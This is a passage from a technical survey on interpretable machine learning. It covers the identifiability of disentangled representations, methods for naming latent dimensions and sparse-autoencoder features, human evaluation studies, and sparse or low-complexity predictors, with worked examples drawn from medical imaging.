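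The two-part design needs this kind of guarantee, because it covers the encoder as well as the predictor. But two of its assumptions conflict when the predictor is linear. If a disease changes the variances of Gaussian factors, the best classifier needs squared terms. In the two-group example, suppose the first group is healthy, the second has the disease, the groups are equally large and all the means are zero. The log-odds of disease are then −1.04 + 0.375s₁² + 0.25s₂². Lung-shape values of 3 and −3 are equally strong signs of disease, but a linear predictor has to treat them as opposites. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the linear predictor that Taeb and colleagues used. It could still apply to a predictor with squared terms, which would also be easy to read because each factor would still contribute separately.

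One step of the proof also seems to be wrong. Taeb and colleagues state that a continuous, one-to-one map that preserves Gaussian distributions must be linear, which would leave only linear mixtures like B to rule out. Suppose we rotate each point on the graph of s₁ and s₂ around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This map isn't linear, but it leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged because that distribution is symmetric under rotation.

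Changing the variances rules out this swirl, but a similar one is still possible with only two label values. In the two-group example, it moves points along the ellipses on which the ratio of the two groups' densities is constant, at speeds that leave both distributions unchanged. Each further label value makes such a map harder to construct, which may be why Khemakhem and colleagues need so many. The gap matters because Taeb and colleagues present needing only two values as an advantage of their theorem. Requiring more labels or restricting the decoder further could probably close it.

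The assumption that style factors are unrelated to the label may be unrealistic in hospitals. Very ill patients may be more likely to have an X-ray taken with a portable machine, so the word "portable" on the image would be related to the label. A poster on the same work, *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions*, by Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, lists dependence between style factors and labels as work in progress. Until the theory covers this case, it can't guarantee that CLAP keeps scanner effects out of the dimensions it uses to predict disease.

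### What CLAP recovered in experiments

Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP on MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, three object-image datasets with known factors. They created yes-or-no labels from some of the factors: shape, size and colour for MPI3D, colour and size for Shapes3D, and object type and lighting for SmallNORB. One Shapes3D label was "yes" if the object's size was at most 5 and its colour was at least 3, on scales from 0 to 9. CLAP's accuracy was above 0.99 on all three datasets. In the latent traversals, each dimension with a substantial weight appeared to change one of the chosen factors.

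These datasets don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. The factors take a few discrete values, so they aren't Gaussian, and they aren't always independent within a label. For example, among the images with a "no" for the Shapes3D label above, every object of size 5 or less has a colour below 3. The good results therefore suggest that CLAP can work outside the conditions of the theorem, but they don't confirm it.

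The MPI3D predictor must have received information about shape through more than one dimension, although the traversals suggest a cleaner separation. One label is "yes" for cones and pyramids, and another is "yes" for cylinders, hexagonal objects and pyramids. If only one dimension carried shape, a linear predictor could separate shapes only by a cut-off along that dimension, so each group would have to sit together at one end. No ordering of the six shapes allows this for both groups, because pyramids belong to both, cones only to the first, cylinders only to the second and cubes to neither. At least one shape would therefore get a wrong answer on one of the labels. If the shapes are equally common, average accuracy over the four MPI3D labels couldn't exceed about 96%, but the predictor reached 99%. CLAP may have used two dimensions for shape, or a dimension that looked like size or colour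 may also have carried some information about shape.

Taeb and colleagues judged recovery by looking at traversals, although the true factors were available and a disentanglement score might have settled the question. They also chose the training settings by inspecting traversals on the training images. They reasonably argue that this matches how an expert would use the method, but it means that human judgement helped select the models that looked disentangled.

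Taeb and colleagues compared CLAP with self-explaining neural networks (SENN), which use another network to choose the weights for each image. SENN illustrates a dimension with prototypes, the training images that represent it best. The prototypes for a single dimension differed in colour, shape and camera angle, and Taeb and colleagues concluded that SENN had mixed the factors. The prototypes were harder to interpret, but even a perfect size dimension could have prototypes of many colours and shapes, as long as the objects were all large. The comparison therefore supports the claim that traversals are easier to read more strongly than the claim that SENN's encoder is worse.

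The ablations, in which they removed parts of CLAP and retrained it on MPI3D, are more informative because the method of display stayed the same:

| Version of CLAP | Result |
|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | Some dimensions served to draw the image and others to predict the label |
| Prediction encoder only | Accurate predictions, but several factors changed in one traversal |
| One label instead of four | Weaker recovery of the true factors |

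Without the sparsity penalty, a doctor could see a large contribution from a dimension whose traversal showed almost no change. The prediction-only version shows the rotation problem in practice, since it predicted well from mixed dimensions. The theorem can in principle apply with one yes-or-no label, but recovery was worse with one label than with four, which is a concern for anyone with a single diagnosis to predict. Limited data or the gap in the proof might explain the difference.

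For chest X-rays, the researchers used 14 yes-or-no disease labels and compared CLAP with CCVAE, a model by Joy and colleagues that also uses labels in training. CLAP seems no less accurate, scoring 0.903 to CCVAE's 0.898. Heart shape and lung shape changed in separate dimensions in CLAP's traversals but changed together in CCVAE's. CLAP also gave lung shape a larger weight for lung infiltration than for atelectasis (a collapsed lung or part of one), which the researchers found medically sensible. These results are promising, but nobody knows the true factors behind these images, so the researchers couldn't check their names for the dimensions against them.

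### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Even when the true factors are unknown, researchers can train a model twice and compare the results. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A model is statistically identifiable if every successful training run gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if every successful run recovers the true factors, again up to a simple transformation. An encoder that learned B's mixtures every time would be statistically but not structurally identifiable. So if two well-trained runs disagree about the dimensions, at least one of them must be wrong, but both could still be wrong if they agree.

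The paper also allows for small errors. Let f and f′ be encoders from two successful runs. The model is statistically ε-nearly identifiable if some simple transformation h always brings them within ε of each other:

‖f − h ∘ f′‖ ≤ ε.

Structural near-identifiability compares an encoder with the true factors rather than with a second encoder. The distance is the worst case over the data, ignoring events of probability zero, so a small ε is a strict requirement.

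Nelson and colleagues then ask how much a decoder can distort distances. Suppose that it never stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. If training fixes the model's final outputs, they prove that the encoders from two runs match up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error of at most

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. With L = 0 the match is exact. But the bound grows quickly at first: a distortion of 1% makes the square root about 0.14, and a distortion of 10% makes it about 0.46. It is therefore most useful for decoders that nearly preserve distances. In experiments with pairs of small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, encoders did agree more closely when the researchers limited this distortion.

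A rigid transformation still includes the rotation from A to B. To remove it, Nelson and colleagues apply independent component analysis (ICA) to the finished latent space. They first whiten the space, which means rescaling it so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the dimensions as independent as possible, usually by finding the directions in which the data is least Gaussian. For example, if two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distribution of their sum peaks in the middle and is closer to a bell curve than the distribution of either factor alone. ICA can use this difference to undo the mixture. It can't separate the two standard normal factors in the opening example, because their joint distribution is the same in every direction.

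Recovering the true factors requires stronger conditions than getting consistent dimensions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct perfectly, and the process that turns factors into images must roughly preserve distances. This last condition rules out the construction behind the impossibility theorem. Mixing evenly spread factors without changing their distribution requires stretching some distances and compressing others, and a decoder that nearly preserves distances can't compensate for much of that.

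Some simple images meet the distance condition. Moving a white square slightly to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever the square starts. The same increase in width adds more pixels to a large square than to a small one, but this distortion is limited if the sizes stay within a suitable range. For photographs or X-rays, the condition is hard to check, which Nelson and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Like CLAP's, their theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

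They tested the recipe on four image datasets with known factors, using an ordinary autoencoder without a KL penalty. Modularity measures how far each dimension encodes only one factor, explicitness measures how much of the information about the factors the latent space captures, and compactness measures how far each factor stays in one dimension. The averages were:

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
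|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

ICA raised modularity from 0.39 to 0.65 without retraining the autoencoder, which suggests that much of the mixing was linear. On MPI3D, however, the β-TCVAE had a higher modularity (0.51) than the autoencoder with ICA (0.44). The researchers used the true factors to select the best version of each model, so the scores show what the methods can achieve when labels are available for that choice.

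Nelson and colleagues consider compactness less important than the other two measures, but it matters for a simple predictor. If lung shape takes up three dimensions, its contribution is split into three parts, and the doctor has to recognise that they belong together. The β-VAE and β-TCVAE did better on compactness.

For large pretrained models, ICA removed only part of the disagreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues compared it with the best rigid transformation, found by matching the two models' representations of the same inputs. ICA has a harder task because it works on each model separately. It achieved 25% of the possible improvement for two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 59% for the best pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. Two runs of such a model could therefore give a predictor noticeably different dimensions. The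 features of sparse autoencoders can also vary between runs.

The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to detect whether researchers had altered a particular gene, using images from plates (trays of cell samples) it hadn't seen in training. Images differ between plates for technical reasons, much as X-rays differ between scanners. For the gene MTOR, the average AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original dimensions, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation after whitening lowered the score to 0.679.

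The random rotation is a useful control because it keeps all the information and changes only the directions of the axes. The classifier used gradient-boosted decision trees, which test one dimension at a time, so it benefits when useful information lies along a single axis. ICA scored higher than the random rotation for all six genes in the experiment, though for PLK1 it scored only 0.004 higher than whitening alone. The linear predictor in the opening example scored patients equally well from A and B, but a tree-based model can lose accuracy when the encoder mixes the factors.

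## How latent dimensions are given names

Encoder A from the previous section recovers the true factors, but for the first patient it outputs the numbers 1 and −1, without the names "lung shape" and "heart shape". Identifiability fixes the dimensions only up to order and scale, so an equally good encoder could put heart shape first or reverse the sign of lung shape. Someone has to name each dimension and say in which direction the property increases. The names don't affect the predictor's calculation, so checking its accuracy won't reveal a wrong name.

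### Latent traversal

The most common way to name a dimension is to change it and see what happens to the image. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this procedure in their IBM patent application. A program encodes an image, adds noise to only one latent dimension and decodes the result. It repeats this with different amounts of noise, between 0 and 1 if the dimensions are suitably normalised. A human expert looks at the decoded images, decides what property is changing, and then moves on to the next dimension. For pictures of faces, the first few names might be hair colour, skin tone and the direction the face is pointing.

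A traversal is supposed to help find out whether the dimensions are disentangled, but the inventors cite disentanglement to explain why adding noise to one dimension changes only one concept. Someone who already believes they are disentangled will look for a single property in each row of images, and may stop looking after finding one. Raising the first dimension of encoder B by 1 raises both lung shape and heart shape by 0.71. The lungs take up more of the image, so a hurried expert could easily call this dimension "lung shape".

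Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, demonstrated this problem on pictures of coloured rooms. They began with a latent space in which one dimension controlled wall colour and another controlled floor colour. When they rotated the axes, the dimensions stayed statistically independent, but each traversal changed both colours. People notice this easily, and Zhu and colleagues found that software can too. They used an image network to measure how different neighbouring pictures in a traversal looked, and added up the differences. The total was lowest when the axes lined up with wall colour and floor colour.

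They turned this total into a score that needs no labels and tested it on 1,800 models trained on dSprites. Its rank correlations with two standard disentanglement scores, which require the true factors, were 0.44 and 0.49. Among models with more than four active dimensions, the correlations rose to 0.72 and 0.66. A model that encodes only a few factors can have very simple traversals, which makes the score unreliable. The score could help researchers choose an encoder whose dimensions are worth naming, but it can't name them.

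A traversal also shows only what the decoder does with a value, while the predictor gets its values from the encoder. Suppose the encoder slightly raises the "lung shape" dimension whenever the word "portable" appears on an X-ray, but the decoder doesn't add the word to the image when that dimension rises. The traversal would show only the lungs changing shape.

### Using measured attributes

If a hospital has recorded attributes of its patients, researchers can calculate the correlation between every latent dimension and every attribute, then name each dimension after the attribute that matches it best. This method uses the encoder's real outputs, and the correlation measures how well each name fits. However, the method can only find attributes that someone has measured. For example, the first dimension of encoder B has a correlation of 0.71 with both lung shape and heart shape. If the hospital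 had measured only lung shape, that correlation would look like decent evidence for naming the dimension "lung shape", which would be wrong.

Searching many dimensions also produces matches by chance. *Attri-VAE* (Cetin, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) studied MRI scans of healthy hearts and hearts damaged by a heart attack, with 70 scans for training and 30 for testing. It reports the highest rank correlation between an attribute and any of the model's 64 dimensions, which was 0.46 for a β-VAE. If this was calculated on the 30 test scans, it may mean very little, because the largest of 64 chance correlations in a sample that small would typically be around 0.45.

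Their own model, the Attri-VAE, works the other way round. The researchers first choose an attribute, such as the volume of the left ventricle, and assign it to a dimension. During training, they add a penalty that makes the dimension rank patients in the same order as the attribute does. For a pair of patients with latent values z and z′ and attribute values a and a′, the penalty is

|tanh(δ(z − z′)) − sgn(a − a′)|.

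The sign function, sgn, is 1 if the first patient has the larger attribute value and −1 if the second does. Tanh squashes the latent difference into the range from −1 to 1, and δ, which Cetin and colleagues set to 10, controls how sharply. If the first patient has the larger ventricle, the penalty is about 0.005 when that patient's latent value is higher by 0.3 and about 1.995 when it is lower by 0.3. The training program averages the penalty over all pairs in a batch, multiplies it by 200 and adds it to the β-VAE's loss, along with a loss for classifying the patient as healthy or not.

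They then measured how well a linear model could predict each attribute from a single dimension, with 1 as the best possible score:

| Attribute | β-VAE | Attri-VAE | Visible change in traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle volume | 0.14 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Heart muscle volume | 0.02 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Gender | 0.19 | 0.98 | No |
| Age | 0.12 | 0.93 | No |
| Tobacco use | 0.19 | 0.70 | No |

The ordering penalty seems to produce most of the improvement. Without the classification loss, the average over the seven shape and clinical attributes fell only from 0.90 to 0.86.

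Gender had the highest score of any of these attributes, yet Cetin and colleagues say that the images don't visibly change along the gender dimension. The encoder may detect a feature of the scans that correlates with gender but that the decoder doesn't reproduce clearly enough to see. The correlation is well supported among these patients, but a doctor who reads that gender contributed 0.3 to a score can't see which part of the scan that refers to.

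The penalty also doesn't keep other information out of a dimension. A dimension can rank patients perfectly by ventricle volume and still carry information about something else, as long as the effect is too small to change the order. The β-VAE's ordinary penalty is meant to discourage this. Only seven of the 64 dimensions are named, one for each attribute, and the classifier also receives the 57 unnamed ones.

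### Building one concept from several dimensions

Assigning each word to one dimension assumes that words and factors match one to one. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) argue in *CoLiDR* that they often don't. Their examples come from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that people have labelled with concepts such as "black hair" and "wavy hair". Black hair combines a colour with the features that make up hair, and a black beard has the same colour. If "black hair" were a single factor, independent of all the others, the model couldn't represent what it shares with the beard. "Attractiveness", another CelebA label, is subjective and presumably depends on many factors.

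CoLiDR therefore adds a step between the latent dimensions and the predictor. A β-VAE first learns the factors without labels. Each factor zⱼ then goes through its own small neural network aⱼ, and each concept is a weighted sum of the results:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁(z₁) + … + wᵢₖaₖ(zₖ).

CoLiDR learns its concepts from human labels, so they have names from the start, and its predictor uses them. Because each small network receives only one factor, a reader can still see how much each factor added to a concept such as "black hair". The design also allows extra concepts that nobody has labelled. Sinha and colleagues report that CoLiDR performs about as well as other concept-based models, and that correcting a wrong concept value can fix a wrong prediction.

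This is a sensible answer to the mismatch between words and factors, but the factors still have no names. If "black hair" gets most of its score from dimensions 4 and 9, the reader needs traversals of both to know whether the model is using the hair or, say, a dark background. A sum of separate functions of each factor also can't represent a concept that depends on comparing two factors, such as "hair and beard of different colours".

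### Naming features automatically

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect one by one, so a language model usually names them. A program runs a large collection of text through the model under study, finds the passages in which a feature is most active, and prompts a second language model to describe what they have in common. The description can easily be too narrow, because the program selects extreme cases. If a feature is very active on contracts and moderately active on other formal writing, the strongest examples will all be contracts, and the feature will probably be named "contracts".

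Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish descriptions of the inputs that activate a feature from descriptions of the feature's effect on the text the model generates. The two descriptions can differ for the same feature. The first kind is the relevant one in the two-part design because the simple predictor uses the activations directly.

For images, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) names features without written descriptions. It trains an SAE on the activations of CLIP, a model that learned to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Because words and images share one space, a program can compare a feature's direction with the vectors for a list of words and name the feature after the closest word. A linear classifier then makes predictions from the named features. According to the paper, the names are generally appropriate, and the same set of named features works for several classification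 tasks without being relearned for each.

Some word on the list will always be closest, however, even if none fits. Its similarity score may not reveal the poor fit, because vectors in CLIP tend to be similar anyway. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, a model trained on images alone. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Scores based on how similar a feature's activating images are were correspondingly higher with CLIP, though the features were not necessarily more coherent. They compared images with images, not with words, but their result is a good reason to judge a name by how far it beats the other candidates rather than by its raw similarity.

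### Testing a name

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's description as a hypothesis that should correctly predict the feature's behaviour. A tester who has the name, but not the latent values, guesses which new inputs have high values. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a name weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of inputs that activate the feature. Correct predictions on unseen inputs, including ones that don't activate the feature, are better evidence. The strongest tests add near misses and check that the description doesn't fit similar features equally well.

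Tests of a name should include near misses, because easier tests can't distinguish a correct name from a roughly correct one. Suppose we have called encoder B's first dimension "lung shape". A patient with a lung-shape value of 2 and a heart-shape value of 0 has a latent value of 1.41, and a patient with 0 for both has a latent value of 0. These values fit the name. But a patient with a lung-shape value of 0 and a heart-shape value of 2 also has a latent value of 1.41, so the dimension also depends on heart shape. We would miss this if we didn't test such patients. In text, a feature called "past tense" should stay active when we replace the verb but keep the tense, and switch off when we change only the tense.

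Language models can test the descriptions of SAE features as well as write them. In a method called fuzzing, a program marks words in a set of passages. In some passages it marks the words that activated the feature, and in others it marks words that didn't. The language model reads the description and decides which passages have the right words marked. The score is the AUROC of its answers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores require a language model that has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random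 vector every time it occurred, so that no feature could respond consistently to a word. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama-3.1-70B to write and test descriptions of them.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse.

Heap and colleagues consider the possibility that the nameable features in a random network come from the text. Suppose that a word's vector is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, where the same entries of z are active, so an SAE could still find them. Real networks do more than multiply matrices, and the researchers leave open how much of the result this explains. They did find that features in the random models tended to respond to one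 or a few words at every depth, whereas features in the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers.

So the fuzzing scores may be good measures of whether a name fits a feature, but they don't measure whether the feature represents anything beyond the presence of a word. If a feature responds only to the word *however*, then "the word *however*" is a correct description and an easy one to write. In the two-part design, a linear predictor on features like these could have accurate names throughout and still do little more than count words, which doesn't require a language model.

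By contrast, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automatic scores did separate trained single-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that their own results for the smallest models agree with the first finding, and that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts needn't be rare. A knight fork, for example, may come up often, while most words appear in few sentences. The earlier results don't contradict the overlap in the largest Pythia model, but together they suggest that it won't hold everywhere. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models, one text dataset and one naming model, and they explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Their recommendation to include a random model as a baseline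 seems well justified even if the overlap is limited to some settings.

### Whether people can use the dimensions

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested how well people understood the dimensions without relying on names. A participant sees a starting image, a target image and a slider for each latent dimension, and moves the sliders to make the starting image match the target. The image changes immediately as a slider moves. A participant who has realised that the second slider controls size can set it directly instead of by trial and error.

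The researchers first used dSprites and a set of line charts called Sinelines, each made by adding a wave to a straight line. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground truth" model whose sliders were the true factors. All three had five dimensions. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried all three models, and could skip a question after 30 seconds of trying. They completed the following shares of the questions:

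| Dataset | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Sinelines | 34% | 63% | 83% |

Another 60 people did a more conventional test. They looked at traversals, or at example images with low, medium and high values of one dimension, and guessed that dimension's value for a new image. This test didn't reliably separate the models. On Sinelines, people who saw examples were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors. Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures without trying to work out what the dimension meant. Some true factors were also unfairly hard, since a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that hasn't been rotated. People can therefore predict a dimension's value without understanding it, so a test of a name should give participants the name and withhold the example pictures.

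Ross and colleagues recruited 105 people online, 15 for each of seven models trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose true factors are unknown. With five continuous dimensions, people completed 38% of the questions for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE and 62% for the β-TCVAE. The best result, 73%, was for a β-TCVAE that was also trained on digit labels and had an extra control for choosing the digit. Much of its advantage probably came from that control, which every participant in a smaller think-aloud study mentioned. Comparing the unsupervised β-TCVAE (62%) with the autoencoder (38%) is a fairer test of unsupervised disentangling. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which is encouraging but well short of the strict threshold the researchers set to account for running 435 statistical tests.

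With ten dimensions, the results were 35% for the autoencoder and 71% for the model with digit labels. The true gap may be larger, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who completed no questions, which left 42% of the participants for the autoencoder and 88% for the other model. The method needs a decoder, and they expect that it would overwhelm people for models with many tens or hundreds of dimensions.

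In the think-aloud study, ten students could also write their own names for the sliders. For the digit control, four of them independently wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". For one of the continuous dimensions of the same model, the suggestions were "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus". On average, only 20% of participants could name the autoencoder's dimensions. One student felt they understood what some of the β-TCVAE's dimensions did physically, but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

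### Factors without words

That student's difficulty is different from the problem with encoder B, whose dimensions are hard to name because they mix factors. A dimension can also be hard to name because it carries exactly one factor for which people have no word. Whitney's stock-market dimension from the first section, which blends three separate influences on prices, is an example. An analyst could call it "market mood", but that short name leaves out most of what the dimension measures. The analyst could instead replace it with three dimensions that have familiar names, but would then lose the single independent factor that predicted prices best.

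Whitney expects disentangled dimensions to be easy to interpret mainly in areas such as vision and hearing, where people are good at working out what causes what they perceive. Even there, the most disentangled representation can be harder to interpret than an alternative. As an example, he imagines a set of videos in which the colour of every object shifts in each frame by an amount that depends on the number of letters in its Arabic name. The most disentangled representation would capture that rule, but most English speakers would find a table of objects and colour changes easier to understand.

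Sometimes more than one set of names fits the same data. Zhu and colleagues point out that we can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and brightness. Both descriptions are familiar and can produce the same colours, so an unsupervised encoder has no information about which one its users want. The choice affects how simple the predictor can be, because a rule about brightness needs one dimension in the second system and all three in the first.

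In medicine, the problem is likely to be worst for patterns that experts haven't identified yet. A radiologist who finds one could invent a term and define it with a traversal and a few example scans. The term would be meaningful to other people if a second radiologist, given only that definition, could pick out the new patients with high values on the dimension and reject the near misses.

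## The simple predictor and how to read it

A doctor can check how the predictor turns the values of the latent dimensions into a diagnosis if those dimensions are named correctly and the calculation is short enough to follow.

### What counts as low-complexity

A low-complexity predictor uses few dimensions and combines them simply enough for a person to redo the calculation. How it combines them matters as much as how many it uses. Adding up ten contributions is easy, but including the product of every pair of dimensions would add 45 terms.

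Researchers can test this on people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how it behaves when one variable changes, and notes that no standard protocol exists for such tests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) sets a stricter standard. It requires every input to make sense by itself, so one unnamed dimension disqualifies even a sum of three terms.

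Chakraborty and colleagues count not only random forests and boosted trees as low-complexity, but also linear models, simple decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. One of their patent claims even allows any "parametric model", which taken literally includes deep neural networks. The table shows roughly how much work it would take to redo one prediction from ten latent dimensions, using invented but realistic model sizes:

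| Predictor | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 10 multiplications and a sum |
| Decision tree of depth 4 | Up to 4 comparisons |
| 300 boosted trees of depth 4 | Up to 1,200 comparisons and a sum |
| Random forest of 300 trees of depth 10 | Up to 3,000 comparisons and a vote |
| Nearest neighbours among 10,000 patients | 10,000 distances, each over 10 dimensions |

Linear models and small trees pass easily. Large collections of trees fail, except for boosted trees that make only one comparison each. Each of these trees depends on a single dimension, so we can add up all the trees for lung shape and draw the result as one curve.

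Nearest neighbours is harder to classify. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it as an example of a transparent procedure, since anyone can understand finding the most similar past case and copying its label. Seeing the most similar past patients might well help a doctor, but it doesn't show how much lung shape counted towards the diagnosis. The method also has a problem with latent dimensions, because identifiability doesn't fix their scale. Doubling the scale of one dimension can change which patients are nearest, and the method has no weights that could be adjusted to compensate.

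### Reading a weighted sum

Suppose that a logistic regression predicts lung infiltration from three standardised dimensions, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across patients. The intercept is −1.0. For one invented patient, the calculation is:

| Dimension | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung shape | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Heart shape | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chest width | −0.1 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

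The contributions add up to 2.0, and the intercept brings the score down to 1.0. The probability of disease is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73.

Contributions add up in the score but not in the probability. Without the 1.8 from lung shape, this patient's score would be −0.8 and the probability 0.31, so lung shape adds 42 percentage points. For someone already at a score of 4.0, the same 1.8 would raise the probability only from 0.98 to 0.997.

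Taeb and colleagues call a dimension's weight its global relevance and its contribution to a score its local relevance. The two can differ a lot. Chest width has one eighth the weight of heart shape, but it contributes half as much to this patient's score because the patient's chest is unusually wide.

Comparing weights only makes sense if the dimensions are on similar scales. If the encoder's values for lung shape were ten times larger, its weight would be 0.12, and lung shape would look less important than heart shape even though its contribution would still be 1.8. Standardising the dimensions first avoids this problem.

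Contributions also need a baseline. A contribution of wᵢzᵢ compares the patient with someone whose value is zero, which is the average after standardisation. An average patient's score is the intercept, −1.0, which gives a probability of 0.27. A doctor may prefer to compare the patient with healthy people. If mᵢ is the average value in the comparison group, the contribution becomes wᵢ(zᵢ − mᵢ), and the starting score becomes b + w₁m₁ + … + wₖmₖ.

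Suppose that healthy people have an average lung-shape value of −0.5 and averages of zero for the other two dimensions. With healthy people as the baseline, the starting score is −1.6 and our patient's lung shape contributes 2.4, but the final score is still 1.0. The choice of baseline can even change a contribution's sign. For a patient with a lung-shape value of −0.2, lung shape contributes −0.24 compared with the average patient but +0.36 compared with healthy people. Both figures are correct, so an explanation has to include its baseline.

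A predictor that chooses among many classes calculates a score for each class and picks the highest, so only the differences between scores matter. For example, adding 1 to the lung-shape weight for every disease would change all the lung-shape contributions without changing any prediction. To explain why a model chose one disease over another, we should therefore subtract the contributions for the second disease from those for the first.

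### Using fewer features

If an encoder produces thousands of dimensions, a readable linear predictor has to ignore most of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, took ordinary image and text networks, which nobody had trained to disentangle anything, and replaced the last layer of each with a sparse one. They standardised the features and minimised the prediction error plus an elastic net penalty:

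λ[(1 − α) · ½‖w‖₂² + α‖w‖₁].

The first term inside the brackets penalises the squared weights, which shrinks them. The second penalises their absolute size, which sets many to exactly zero. The researchers fitted the layer with a series of λ values and kept the sparsest version whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features per class reduced accuracy only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.2%. On other tasks, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4% for classifying ten types of scene and rose from 72.7% to 77.1% for detecting insulting comments.

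Showing people only the largest weights of an ordinary dense layer might seem to do the same job with less effort. To test this, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy using only the features with the largest weights (ten for ImageNet, five for film reviews), and then using only the others:

| Task | Layer | All features | Largest weights only | The others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
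| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

On film reviews, the dense layer's five largest weights alone did little better than guessing, which gets about 50%, and the model was nearly as accurate without them. Listing those five features would have been a badly misleading explanation of its predictions. With the sparse layer, the five largest weights alone gave the same accuracy as the full layer.

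The team also tested whether sparsity helps people predict a model's scores. Online workers saw pictures representing five features that a model used for a class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then guessed which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense one (chance was 33%). Accuracy for the dense layer may have been low partly because five of its 2,048 features reveal little about the model's decision, even to someone who understands all five.

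By reading a sparse layer, the researchers also found a fault in a retrained detector of toxic comments. Developers had retrained it because the original treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, but the new version used such words as evidence *against* toxicity. The researchers checked this by adding "christianity" to toxic sentences, and in one case the score fell from 0.51 to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5. The published examples all started just above the threshold, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its importance.

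The weights can be simpler too. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) limits each weight to α, −α or 0, so a person only needs to know which features count for a class and which count against it. The method keeps only the largest weights, an average of five per class, and sets α to their average size. It then retrains the encoder with the weights fixed, and repeats the process several times.

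This seems to have helped on a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds matched the species in training but not in testing. Q-SENN scored 67.3% and an ordinary dense network 39.4%. An earlier method that also selected and retrained 50 features, but didn't round the weights, reached 64.1%, so rounding can explain only a small part of the gain.

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave every class exactly five of 50 features. Each has a weight of 1 and there is no intercept, so a class's score is the sum of its five features. An optimisation program chooses features that correlate with their classes and aren't too similar to each other, and the encoder then adapts to that choice. In one trained model, Rottweilers and Dobermans share every feature except one located on the head. This makes some mistakes predictable, and the model did misclassify a Doberman whose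 head was out of view.

The successor, which Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, introduced, gives more pairs of similar classes four features in common. The accuracies on bird species and ImageNet were:

| Predictor | Features per class | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 2,048 | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer, encoder unchanged | 5 | 78.0% | 58.0% |
| Q-SENN | 5 on average | 84.7% | 74.3% |
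| QPM | 5 | 85.1% | 74.2% |
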